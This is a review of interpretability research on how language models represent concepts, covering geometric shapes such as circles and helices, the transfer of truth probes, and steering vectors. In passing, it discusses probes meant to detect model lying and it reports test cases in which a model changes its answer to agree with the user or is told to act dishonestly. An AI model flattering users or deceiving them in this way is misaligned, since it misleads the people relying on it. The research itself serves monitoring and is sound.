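To test whether models use the circles, the researchers posed problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the 49 weekday problems and 143 of the 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125 respectively. They then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day or month and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. When they tried points throughout the circle's plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

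Olah's definition counts a circle as linear if distance from the centre reflects the intensity of the feature, as it did in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace. "Non-linear" in their title refers only to the number of dimensions.

### Why months form a circle

GPT-2 also has a circle of weekdays, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems. A model can evidently form a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain how this could happen. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. If xᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the word's direction in the compressed space,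 the reconstruction is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ(wᵢᵀwⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other words and bᵢ is a constant.

Words in real text are correlated, so this sum can help the network, although the usual account of superposition treats it as noise that the network should keep small or remove with the ReLU. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, and if their directions overlap, each word helps the network reconstruct the other. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better from the passage than from the word alone.

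Months co-occur in a cyclic pattern, with January appearing more often alongside December and February than alongside August. If the correlation between two months depended only on how far apart they were in the year and fell off smoothly with distance, the strongest patterns of variation, apart from a component common to all months, would be cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12), where k is the month's number. A network that had to compress the data would keep these patterns first, which would place the months on a circle. In a test with 12 artificial features correlated this way, an autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, it gave each feature a direction at right angles to the others.

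Related words form clusters for the same reason, as long as the network has too few dimensions or training penalises large weights. Keeping every word separate requires squared weights that sum to roughly the number of words, while using the correlations between words requires a sum of only about the number of dimensions.

Co-occurrence can't explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition form circles even when all pairs of numbers occur together equally often. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to "value-coding" features, which hold quantities the network needs for a calculation. Their example is a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when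 the researchers kept only the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only the coordinates.

A circle in a plot is therefore weak evidence that a model calculates with angles. GPT-2's weekday circle may reflect only which words occur together, though interventions in Mistral and Llama link their circles to the models' answers. The autoencoder is also far simpler than a language model, so while it shows that co-occurrence alone can produce a circle, it doesn't show that co-occurrence produced the circles in GPT-2.

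### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and repeating properties such as their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They approximated the activation for a whole number a from 0 to 99 as a matrix C multiplied by a list of nine numbers:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

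The first entry is a number line. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps, so with T = 10 the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position. With T = 2, the cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and the sine is always zero. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this representation is a helix with several circles.

To test how well a helix fits GPT-J's representation of numbers, researchers gave the model an addition problem, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's value for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21, close to the 8.34 from inserting the actual activation for that number. Fits using the nine strongest principal components (the directions along which the activations varied most) and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 6.13 and 3.09, respectively.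 A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of numbers.

The helix explains other tasks less completely. It did better than principal components for subtracting 23 and for finding whether a number was odd, but worse for dividing by 5 and rounding down (4.55 against 5.24), multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and solving x − a = 0 (4.56 against 4.77). Some information about numbers probably lies outside the helix.

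Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers by rotating these circles, as one turns the hand of a clock. The cosine of a sum of two angles is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

When GPT-J adds two numbers a and b, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for a + b. This step requires a non-linearity because it involves multiplying components of the two helices, which a linear map can't do. Later blocks turn the helix for a + b into the answer.

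City coordinates and numbers both occupy flat subspaces. Any point in the plane of city coordinates represents a possible location, while only points near the helix in the number subspace correspond to numbers. In both cases, researchers can change one value to another by replacing the entire part of the activation that lies in the subspace. But if they move an activation gradually in a straight line from one number to another, it leaves the helix along the way.

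### Steering along curves

On the idealised circle of weekdays, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, so no day's probe would score highly there. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested such paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28, kept the 64 strongest principal components and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one average to another, either in a straight line or along the curve.

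Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single value. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's answer probabilities without intervening, and measured how far each path deviated from it.

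| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked in reverse, starting with a path through the normal answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line. This is stronger evidence than the table, because they did not optimize the search to match the activation curve.

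The straight and curved paths start and end at the same averages, so the curve helps with the values in between but not with simply changing Monday to Thursday. All the curves lie inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, so the experiment is evidence against straight paths but not against linear subspaces.

Steering in a straight line can also distort a model's uncertainty. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested this on a language model whose predictions followed a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line until the mean reached 500 made the distribution much too wide, while steering along the curve of activations kept the standard deviation close to 100.

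Behaviours such as seeking power have no obvious sequence of values through which to draw a curve. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead maps activations into a space of polynomial features, takes a straight step there and maps the result back. It reports consistent improvements over straight steering in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On artificial data, the advantage was greatest when the curvature was high.

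Their direct evidence that activation spaces are curved is less convincing. They train a network that generates activations from short codes, then divide the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between their codes. They take a ratio above 1 as a sign of curvature, but a flat map that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3, so the result means little unless the two scales match. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the data are sparse.

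*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's outputs to learn a measure of distance, which removes the need for labelled averages. Straight steering is the special case where the shortest path is a straight line. The method reliably reached the target in four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when the set of possible answers was small.

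### Tokens stored by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a representation that, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't fit inside linear subspaces that can be replaced separately. The researchers trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden state, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored every position in the same directions and distinguished positions by magnitude.

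A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the first token contributes +1 for A or −1 for B, and the second contributes +0.1 for A or −0.1 for B. The four possible sequences have these values:

AA = 1.1, AB = 0.9, BA = −0.9, BB = −1.1.

The sign of the value gives the first token. But from the highest value to the lowest, the second token alternates A, B, A, B, so no single threshold can separate the As from the Bs. The network has to identify the first token and subtract its contribution before it can read the second. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one token at a time.

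Changing the second token is easier than reading it, because going from A to B always means subtracting 0.2, whatever the first token is. An onion representation therefore has a fixed displacement for each change but no linear readout, which shows why the two properties need separate tests.

The researchers looked for separate subspaces by rotating the hidden state, assigning each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the sequence, and swapping the coordinates for chosen positions between two inputs. They repeated this for pairs of neighbouring tokens, then tried adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to position. The table shows the percentage of times each edit produced the intended sequence.

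| Edit | 64 dimensions | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Token vectors scaled by position | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Larger networks have linear subspaces. Scaled vectors work in them too, probably because these networks also close their input gates in order as they read, which the scaling can imitate. In the 64-dimensional networks, even an ordinary non-linear probe failed when it had to output the whole sequence at once, but a probe designed to identify and remove one token at a time was 98 per cent accurate.

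Limited space probably explains the difference. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, but 64 dimensions have room for only 64 directions at right angles to each other. An onion needs to distinguish only 30 directions, each at several magnitudes. However, its contents can be read out only in a fixed order, which works for repeating a sequence but for few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which also have to fit many features into limited space, but they didn't test this.

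### Rare facts

Even within one model, some facts follow a linear rule and others don't. Researchers test this with a linear relational embedding, which approximates the model's route from a subject to an answer. If s is the middle-layer activation for "Miles Davis" and o is the final activation that leads to "trumpet", the approximation is

o ≈ Ws + b,

with the same matrix W and offset b for every musician. Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who developed the method for language models, found that it worked for over 80 per cent of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30 per cent of stars and their constellations.

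In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) traced much of this variation to the training data. For each relation, they counted how often its subjects and answers occurred together and fitted W and b from eight examples. They then used the approximation to edit the model's representations of subjects, for example to make it predict that Miles Davis played the guitar. The success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence and 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone.

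Average success exceeded 90 per cent once the pairs in a relation co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public, it didn't matter how early in training the pairs reached these counts. The evidence covers only three models. Nobody varied the frequencies experimentally, so other differences between frequent and rare relations might explain the result.

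Stars and their constellations are one exception. The pairs co-occurred about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when given a few examples, but edits succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. The model can therefore recall many of these facts without a single linear rule that covers them all, perhaps by storing them individually.

Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder showed a similar pattern for single words. In an 800-dimensional version, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a set standard, while 4,073 others required a non-linear decoder.

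### Does any language model have a non-linear variable?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) stated that there was no known example of a non-linear representation realising a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable here is a quantity in an algorithm, such as the starting day in a calculation, that researchers can change inside the network with the effects the algorithm predicts. Circles and helices aren't counterexamples, because they lie in linear subspaces. Onion representations do involve causal variables, but so far only in small recurrent networks trained on one artificial task.

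The constellations are not a clear counterexample either. A linear relational embedding has to reproduce the model's computation from a star to its constellation. If no single matrix can do this, the model may still represent both the star and the constellation linearly but compute one from the other non-linearly.

A later candidate comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which studied function vectors. Adding one of these vectors to a model's activations makes the model carry out a task. The paper compared ways of reading the answer from the activations in 72 combinations of model and task. Applying the model's own output matrix worked in 61, and rescaling and shifting each coordinate beforehand worked in one more. A small non-linear probe worked in another five, and no method worked in the remaining five. The paper describes the information in the five probe-only cases as non-linearly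 encoded. But an ordinary linear probe can learn any weighted sum of the coordinates, which neither of the simpler methods can do, so it might have worked there too.

Lee and colleagues list another possible counterexample, a representation of the word "an" in the last layer of GPT-2 Large that depends on closeness to central points rather than on a direction. It would count against Geiger and colleagues' claim only if the model also uses it as a variable.

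None of these cases clearly refutes the statement, but that is only weak evidence that no counterexample exists. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that most studies that look for causal variables in language models assume that linear maps will reveal them. Such a search had a success rate of zero on the 64-dimensional GRUs, although the networks had stored every token. Researchers who got the same result in a language model could easily conclude that the variable wasn't there.

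## Does a direction found on one task work on another?

A network can represent a concept linearly on every dataset and still use a different direction on each. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1. For statements about cities, the first number is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while the second is random. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the second number encodes truth this way and the first is random. A probe with weights (1, 0) classifies every city statement correctly but only about half of the sums, while a probe with weights (0, 1) classifies every sum correctly but only about half of the city statements.

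No single probe could do well on both tasks, because the activation (1, −1) could come from a true statement about a city or from a false sum. Any probe gets one of them wrong, so its average accuracy can't exceed 75 per cent. If the irrelevant number is always zero instead, the two directions are still orthogonal and each is still useless on the other task, but a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies everything correctly. Finding orthogonal probes for two tasks therefore doesn't rule out a single direction that works on both.

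Lee and colleagues describe how GloVe's accuracy fell on a larger set of word analogies, which was an early failure of transfer. Most recent research on transfer concerns truth, because a truth direction that worked everywhere could help detect when a model is lying.

### True and false statements

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on LLaMA-2 models using simple statements with a fixed template, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on statements with other templates. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of the same statements, without the model's activations. The table shows the accuracy of both. Guessing would score 0.50.

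| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

A probe trained on comparisons of numbers could distinguish correct translations of Spanish words from incorrect ones, even though the wording gave no clue to which were correct. This is strong evidence that the activations for the two kinds of statement have something in common. But probes trained on a single template could fail on its negation or its opposite.

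Marks and Tegmark attribute these failures to features that correlate with truth on one dataset and with falsehood on another. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, which makes "Paris is in France" both likely text and true, while "Paris is not in France" is likely text but false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that the 70B model gave it was 0.85 for cities and −0.63 for their negations. A probe trained only on cities can therefore rely on association instead of truth. Training it on both datasets makes association useless for predicting which statements are true.

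Transfer also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured transfer by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements about cities had an AUROC near 1 on such statements and near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

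At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of factual statement, so a probe can transfer to a new topic. Transfer to harder statements was worse. A probe trained on statements that counted the cities in a list of two reached only 0.57 on lists of five, though a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of steps needed to check a statement, but acknowledge that harder statements are also longer.

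### Right and wrong answers

Probes usually transfer worse when they are used to predict whether a model's own answer is correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as the general-knowledge sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but between most other pairs they performed much worse than a probe trained on the target dataset.

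In Qwen, the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Calling those other pairs "orthogonal" overstates the result, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how well probes transferred, so it explained about a third of the variation in transfer.

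More varied training data didn't solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues tried three methods on each dataset using probes trained on the other six: a single linear probe, the best weighted sum of six separate probes, and a non-linear mixture of 16 small networks. All three did worse than a linear probe trained on the seventh dataset itself. But one linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven separate ones. They see this as a sign of orthogonality, because adding the separate probes together worked about as well. The result also means that a single direction was nearly enough for all seven tasks, as (1, 1) was in the example.

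Later studies found even lower cosines. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports cosines of at most 0.154 between directions from different datasets in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, compared with about 0.013 for random vectors. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares directions for school science questions (ARC), academic subjects (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The cosines were below 0.15 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, though the directions partly aligned in Gemma-2-2B. Even so, choosing answers with the ARC direction was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate on related MMLU questions than using the model's own probabilities, but it didn't work on TruthfulQA.

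*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports good transfer, whereas Azizian and colleagues found little. A probe trained on TriviaQA activations from Gemma 3 4B scored 0.868 on biology questions, although probes for different datasets selected only partly overlapping sets of neurons.

### What cosine similarity misses

Nearly orthogonal probes can transfer perfectly if the features specific to each probe's own task don't vary on the other task. Suppose an activation has three numbers, one for truth in general, one for truth about cities and one for truth about sums. True statements about cities have the activation (1, 3, 0), true sums have (1, 0, 3), and false ones have the same numbers with the signs reversed. The mean-difference directions are then proportional to (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and their cosine is only 0.1. But the city probe scores every true sum 1 and every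 false one −1, because the second number is always zero for sums.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore use a cosine that takes this variation into account:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test dataset. In the example this "Mahalanobis" cosine is 1. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the second number for sums, it falls to 0.32, and the city probe's AUROC on sums falls from 1 to 0.68. The ordinary cosine stays at 0.1.

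In Llama-3.3-70B, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising than it looks, because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that dataset and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely match its scores will do well too. The result is still a good reason to distrust low ordinary cosines, but it doesn't explain why two probes' scores agree.

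Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement made the truth direction in early and middle layers almost orthogonal to the one found without the question. The facts were the same, so the model probably had not switched to a different concept of truth.

### Three explanations for failed transfer

When a truth probe trained on one dataset fails on another, the model may have no shared concept of truth. The concept may also take up several dimensions, so that each dataset reveals only part of it, or each probe may have learned a shortcut that works only on its own dataset. The most informative test is to train a probe on several datasets, apply it to a new one, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text.

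Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. Their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when it was told to act dishonestly, which made true statements count as lies. A single linear probe trained on all these domains worked well on every one.

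That joint probe shows that one direction can work across all the domains, but it was trained on every one of them. As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones. Success on a new dataset is better evidence of a shared concept. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets improved transfer to a held-out one by 23 to 42 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3B, but GPT-2 stayed at chance. Azizian and colleagues ran the same kind of test on other datasets and found no such success, so how much of a direction is shared seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

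Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes to find domain-specific ones. The new probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions slightly favoured correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly favoured wrong ones. A general direction could therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't use it to produce its answers. However, the test questions were all factual, which gave directions for factual truth an advantage.

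Some of the separation arises when developers turn a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 when tested on agreeing with the user in both the 8B and 70B base models, but 0.59 (8B) and 0.62 (70B) in the chat models.

An earlier proposal was that models represent truth along two directions, a general one and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction accounted for more truth-related variation in early layers, the two were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction accounted for more in later layers. The two-dimensional subspace may therefore be only a stage in the model's processing.

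Shortcuts are a serious problem in studies of a model's own answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer did at least as well as probes on hidden states. The paper also shows that rough rules for labelling answers as correct can create a signal that survives transfer tests, so successful transfer doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

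Probes can find some information about whether an answer is right even when the answer's text contains none. In one task from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, an ant moves around a grid and a candidate answer states where it ends up. The candidate alone gave no clue to whether it was right. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a measure based on the model's output. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored only 0.58.

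In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to remove shortcuts from the training data. They added "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained probes to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Each answer appeared equally often with a fitting and an unfitting word, so its length or style alone could not be used to predict the label. In Gemma-2-2b, probes trained on ordinary labels were slightly better on TriviaQA, the training dataset (AUROC 0.77 against 0.76). The new probes were better on two unseen datasets (0.74 against 0.65 and 0.65 against 0.54). Across three models, they did better in five of the six comparisons on unseen datasets.

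The non-linear probes that produced these results could still use a shortcut. If long answers are usually wrong, a probe can predict that "False" fits a long answer and "True" fits a short one. The improvement may instead come from the added word, which could prompt the model to assess the answer. Poulis and colleagues found that asking for an assessment also improved some kinds of transfer.

Bhandari and colleagues found that non-linear probes outperformed linear ones, and concluded that one direction misses part of the correctness signal. But their label depends on whether correctness and the added word match. This is an exclusive-or, like disc colour in Othello, so a linear probe would fail on it even if the model had one direction for correctness and another for the added word.

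Their evidence on dimensions has the same limitation, but it shows that a small set of directions can fit one dataset and still leave out information the probe needs on another. When they kept only the 64 directions with the most variation in the TriviaQA activations, the probe retained 85 per cent of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA and 56 per cent on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. With 16 directions, it retained 72 per cent on TriviaQA, but its PopQA result was no longer statistically significant.

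For simple statements, a shared concept best explains why probes transferred between tasks, because they did so even where wording could not help them. There is much weaker evidence that models have a general representation of whether their own answers are correct, because much of the apparent signal can be obtained from the text.

### Separate subspaces with the same structure

A model can also reuse the arrangement of a set of concepts without reusing their directions. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each domain and level, they fitted a linear map from the lower concept's activation to the higher concept's, then used the map's inverse to find a vector for each higher concept, such as "part of Japan".

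They tested the vectors on branches of the hierarchy that they hadn't used to fit the maps. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Changed" is the share of cases in which swapping one concept vector for another made the new category more likely than the old one.

| Domain | Correct category | Changed |
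|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 |

In the four models tested, the hierarchies occupied subspaces of about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. These subspaces tended to differ between domains, but concepts were arranged very similarly inside them. "Is a kind of" may therefore have no single direction that works for both athletes and mammals, and comparing only directions would miss the similar arrangement. The results come from examples that the models could classify correctly, so they don't show how models arrange concepts they classify poorly.

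### Directions that fail within a conversation

A direction can stop working even when the questions stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026) trained a probe on true and false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers above true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

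The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day, and tested it during prewritten conversations in which the model discussed its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. The new probe still worked on basic science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it began to score the answers labelled false above those labelled true.

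The activations for particular answers had moved to the other side of the direction. The whole direction hadn't reversed, since the probe still worked on science. The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 86 to 36 per cent on the consciousness questions and from 78 per cent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts. The researchers included chakras partly because the correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute.

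Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the changes reflect the role the model is playing. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have made the claims itself. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in one with 4 billion. The study used only a few conversations and read the activations after the model had received an answer, so it didn't test whether the model uses this direction to choose an answer. In separate experiments, steering at different points in a conversation sometimes had opposite effects.

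### When steering vectors fail

Steering vectors can also fail on individual inputs from the dataset used to find them. Earlier studies had found that a vector that worked on average could have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Braun (2025) looked for measurements that would predict such failures in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The study used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. The datasets contained pairs of prompts that differed in whether the answer showed the behaviour. The steering vector was the difference between the two prompts' activations, averaged over all pairs.

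Vectors were more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. If two pairs have the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. If the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is still (1, 0), but the cosines are only 0.45. Adding this average vector would then leave out most of either pair's difference.

Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. If the two groups overlap, the same step could move some activations well into the other group and barely affect the rest. Both measurements need only the training data, so researchers can identify unreliable vectors before steering the model.

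Braun concludes that steering fails when a direction poorly approximates a behaviour that the model represents non-linearly. Disagreement between the differences doesn't establish this, because a dataset could mix several behaviours that each have their own direction, or its pairs could differ in irrelevant ways. In the example with low cosines, a two-dimensional subspace would contain both differences exactly.

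Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered the model about equally well, so getting a different direction after rewording a prompt doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have found a different behaviour.

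## Do directions carry over to other layers and other models?

Suppose researchers use a linear probe to detect sentiment at layer 14 of a language model, and want to detect it at layer 20 or in a different model. Sentiment may be represented linearly there too, so that a newly trained probe works. It may even have the same direction, so that the old probe works without retraining. Or a single linear map, fitted without sentiment labels, may convert the old direction into the new one, and do the same for many other concepts.

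A concept can stay linear in another layer or model even if its direction changes. For example, if the activation (x, y) becomes (−y, x) in the new space, every linear concept stays linear and one matrix maps all the old directions to the new ones, but every direction turns by 90 degrees. Such a matrix also has to work on concepts that weren't used to fit it. In two dimensions, some matrix maps any two independent directions to any two others, so matching two concepts doesn't show that the matrix works for others. A third concept can test this, because if its old direction was the sum of the first two, its new direction must be the sum of their new directions.

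### Concepts become linear partway through the network

Lee and colleagues collect results on how well probing and steering work at different depths. For sentiment and for making text less toxic, both worked best in middle layers and got worse towards the output. For place locations and book release dates, linear probes improved until about halfway through the network and then levelled off. A study of six behaviours, including refusal and flattery, found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, a layer chosen in advance at 44 per cent depth came within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer, averaged over three concepts.

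Early layers do worse because the network has to compute most concepts before it can represent them. In "not bad", for example, "not" reverses the sentiment of "bad". The phrase's sentiment is an exclusive-or of negation and the adjective's sentiment, like disc colour in Othello, so no linear probe can read it from the separate parts. An attention head has to bring the words together, and a feed-forward block has to combine them and write the result to the residual stream.

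The result then stays there until another block changes it, which would produce a plateau, as with places and dates. A decline needs another cause, such as the partial erasure near the output that *Structure Before Collapse* suggests. A review's sentiment hardly helps to predict the next word if that word is "the", so later blocks could write other information along the same direction. This is only a hypothesis, and a drop in steering effect is weaker evidence for it than a drop in probe accuracy. A vector added near the output passes through few remaining layers, so it could have little effect even if the concept were still perfectly linear.

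### Directions turn between layers

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured mean-difference directions for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. Henry divided each network into segments of depth, each centred on a peak in how well the concept separated the activations, and compared the directions at the two ends of each segment. Their average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, whereas estimation noise alone would give a cosine of 0.970. A single step across a segment boundary turned the direction by about 34 degrees on average. These figures ignore the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no change.

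A low cosine doesn't mean that the old direction has stopped working. Each block adds its output f to the residual stream, so

Δμ(next layer) = Δμ(this layer) + Δf,

where Δμ is again the mean difference for the concept, and Δf is the same difference between the block's outputs. If Δμ is (1, 0) and the block adds (0, 3), the new mean difference is (1, 3), and its cosine with the old one is only 0.32. Yet the old probe (1, 0) separates the two groups exactly as well as before, because nothing has changed along its direction.

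Steering experiments are consistent with this. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a feature's vector from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added it in earlier layers. The vector steered the model about as strongly as it did at layer 28, since the residual stream carried it forward to that layer. The same feature also had close matches in the layers adjacent to layer 28.

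But vectors from different layers don't always work the same way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its reasoning. Vectors at different layers gave similar performance. All except the last layer's vector also shifted the final activation in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 between the shifts. The last layer's vector shifted it in a very different direction, with a cosine of about 0.21 to the others. Steering at an early layer didn't simply reproduce the vectors trained for later layers.

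The angles between concept directions can be more stable across layers than the directions themselves. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), steering directions changed with depth, but the pattern of cosines between directions at the same layer persisted at every depth. This would happen if all the directions rotated together, which would also explain why averaging each vector over many layers before comparing concepts destroyed the pattern. One direction, for a risk-taking persona, rotated much less and kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

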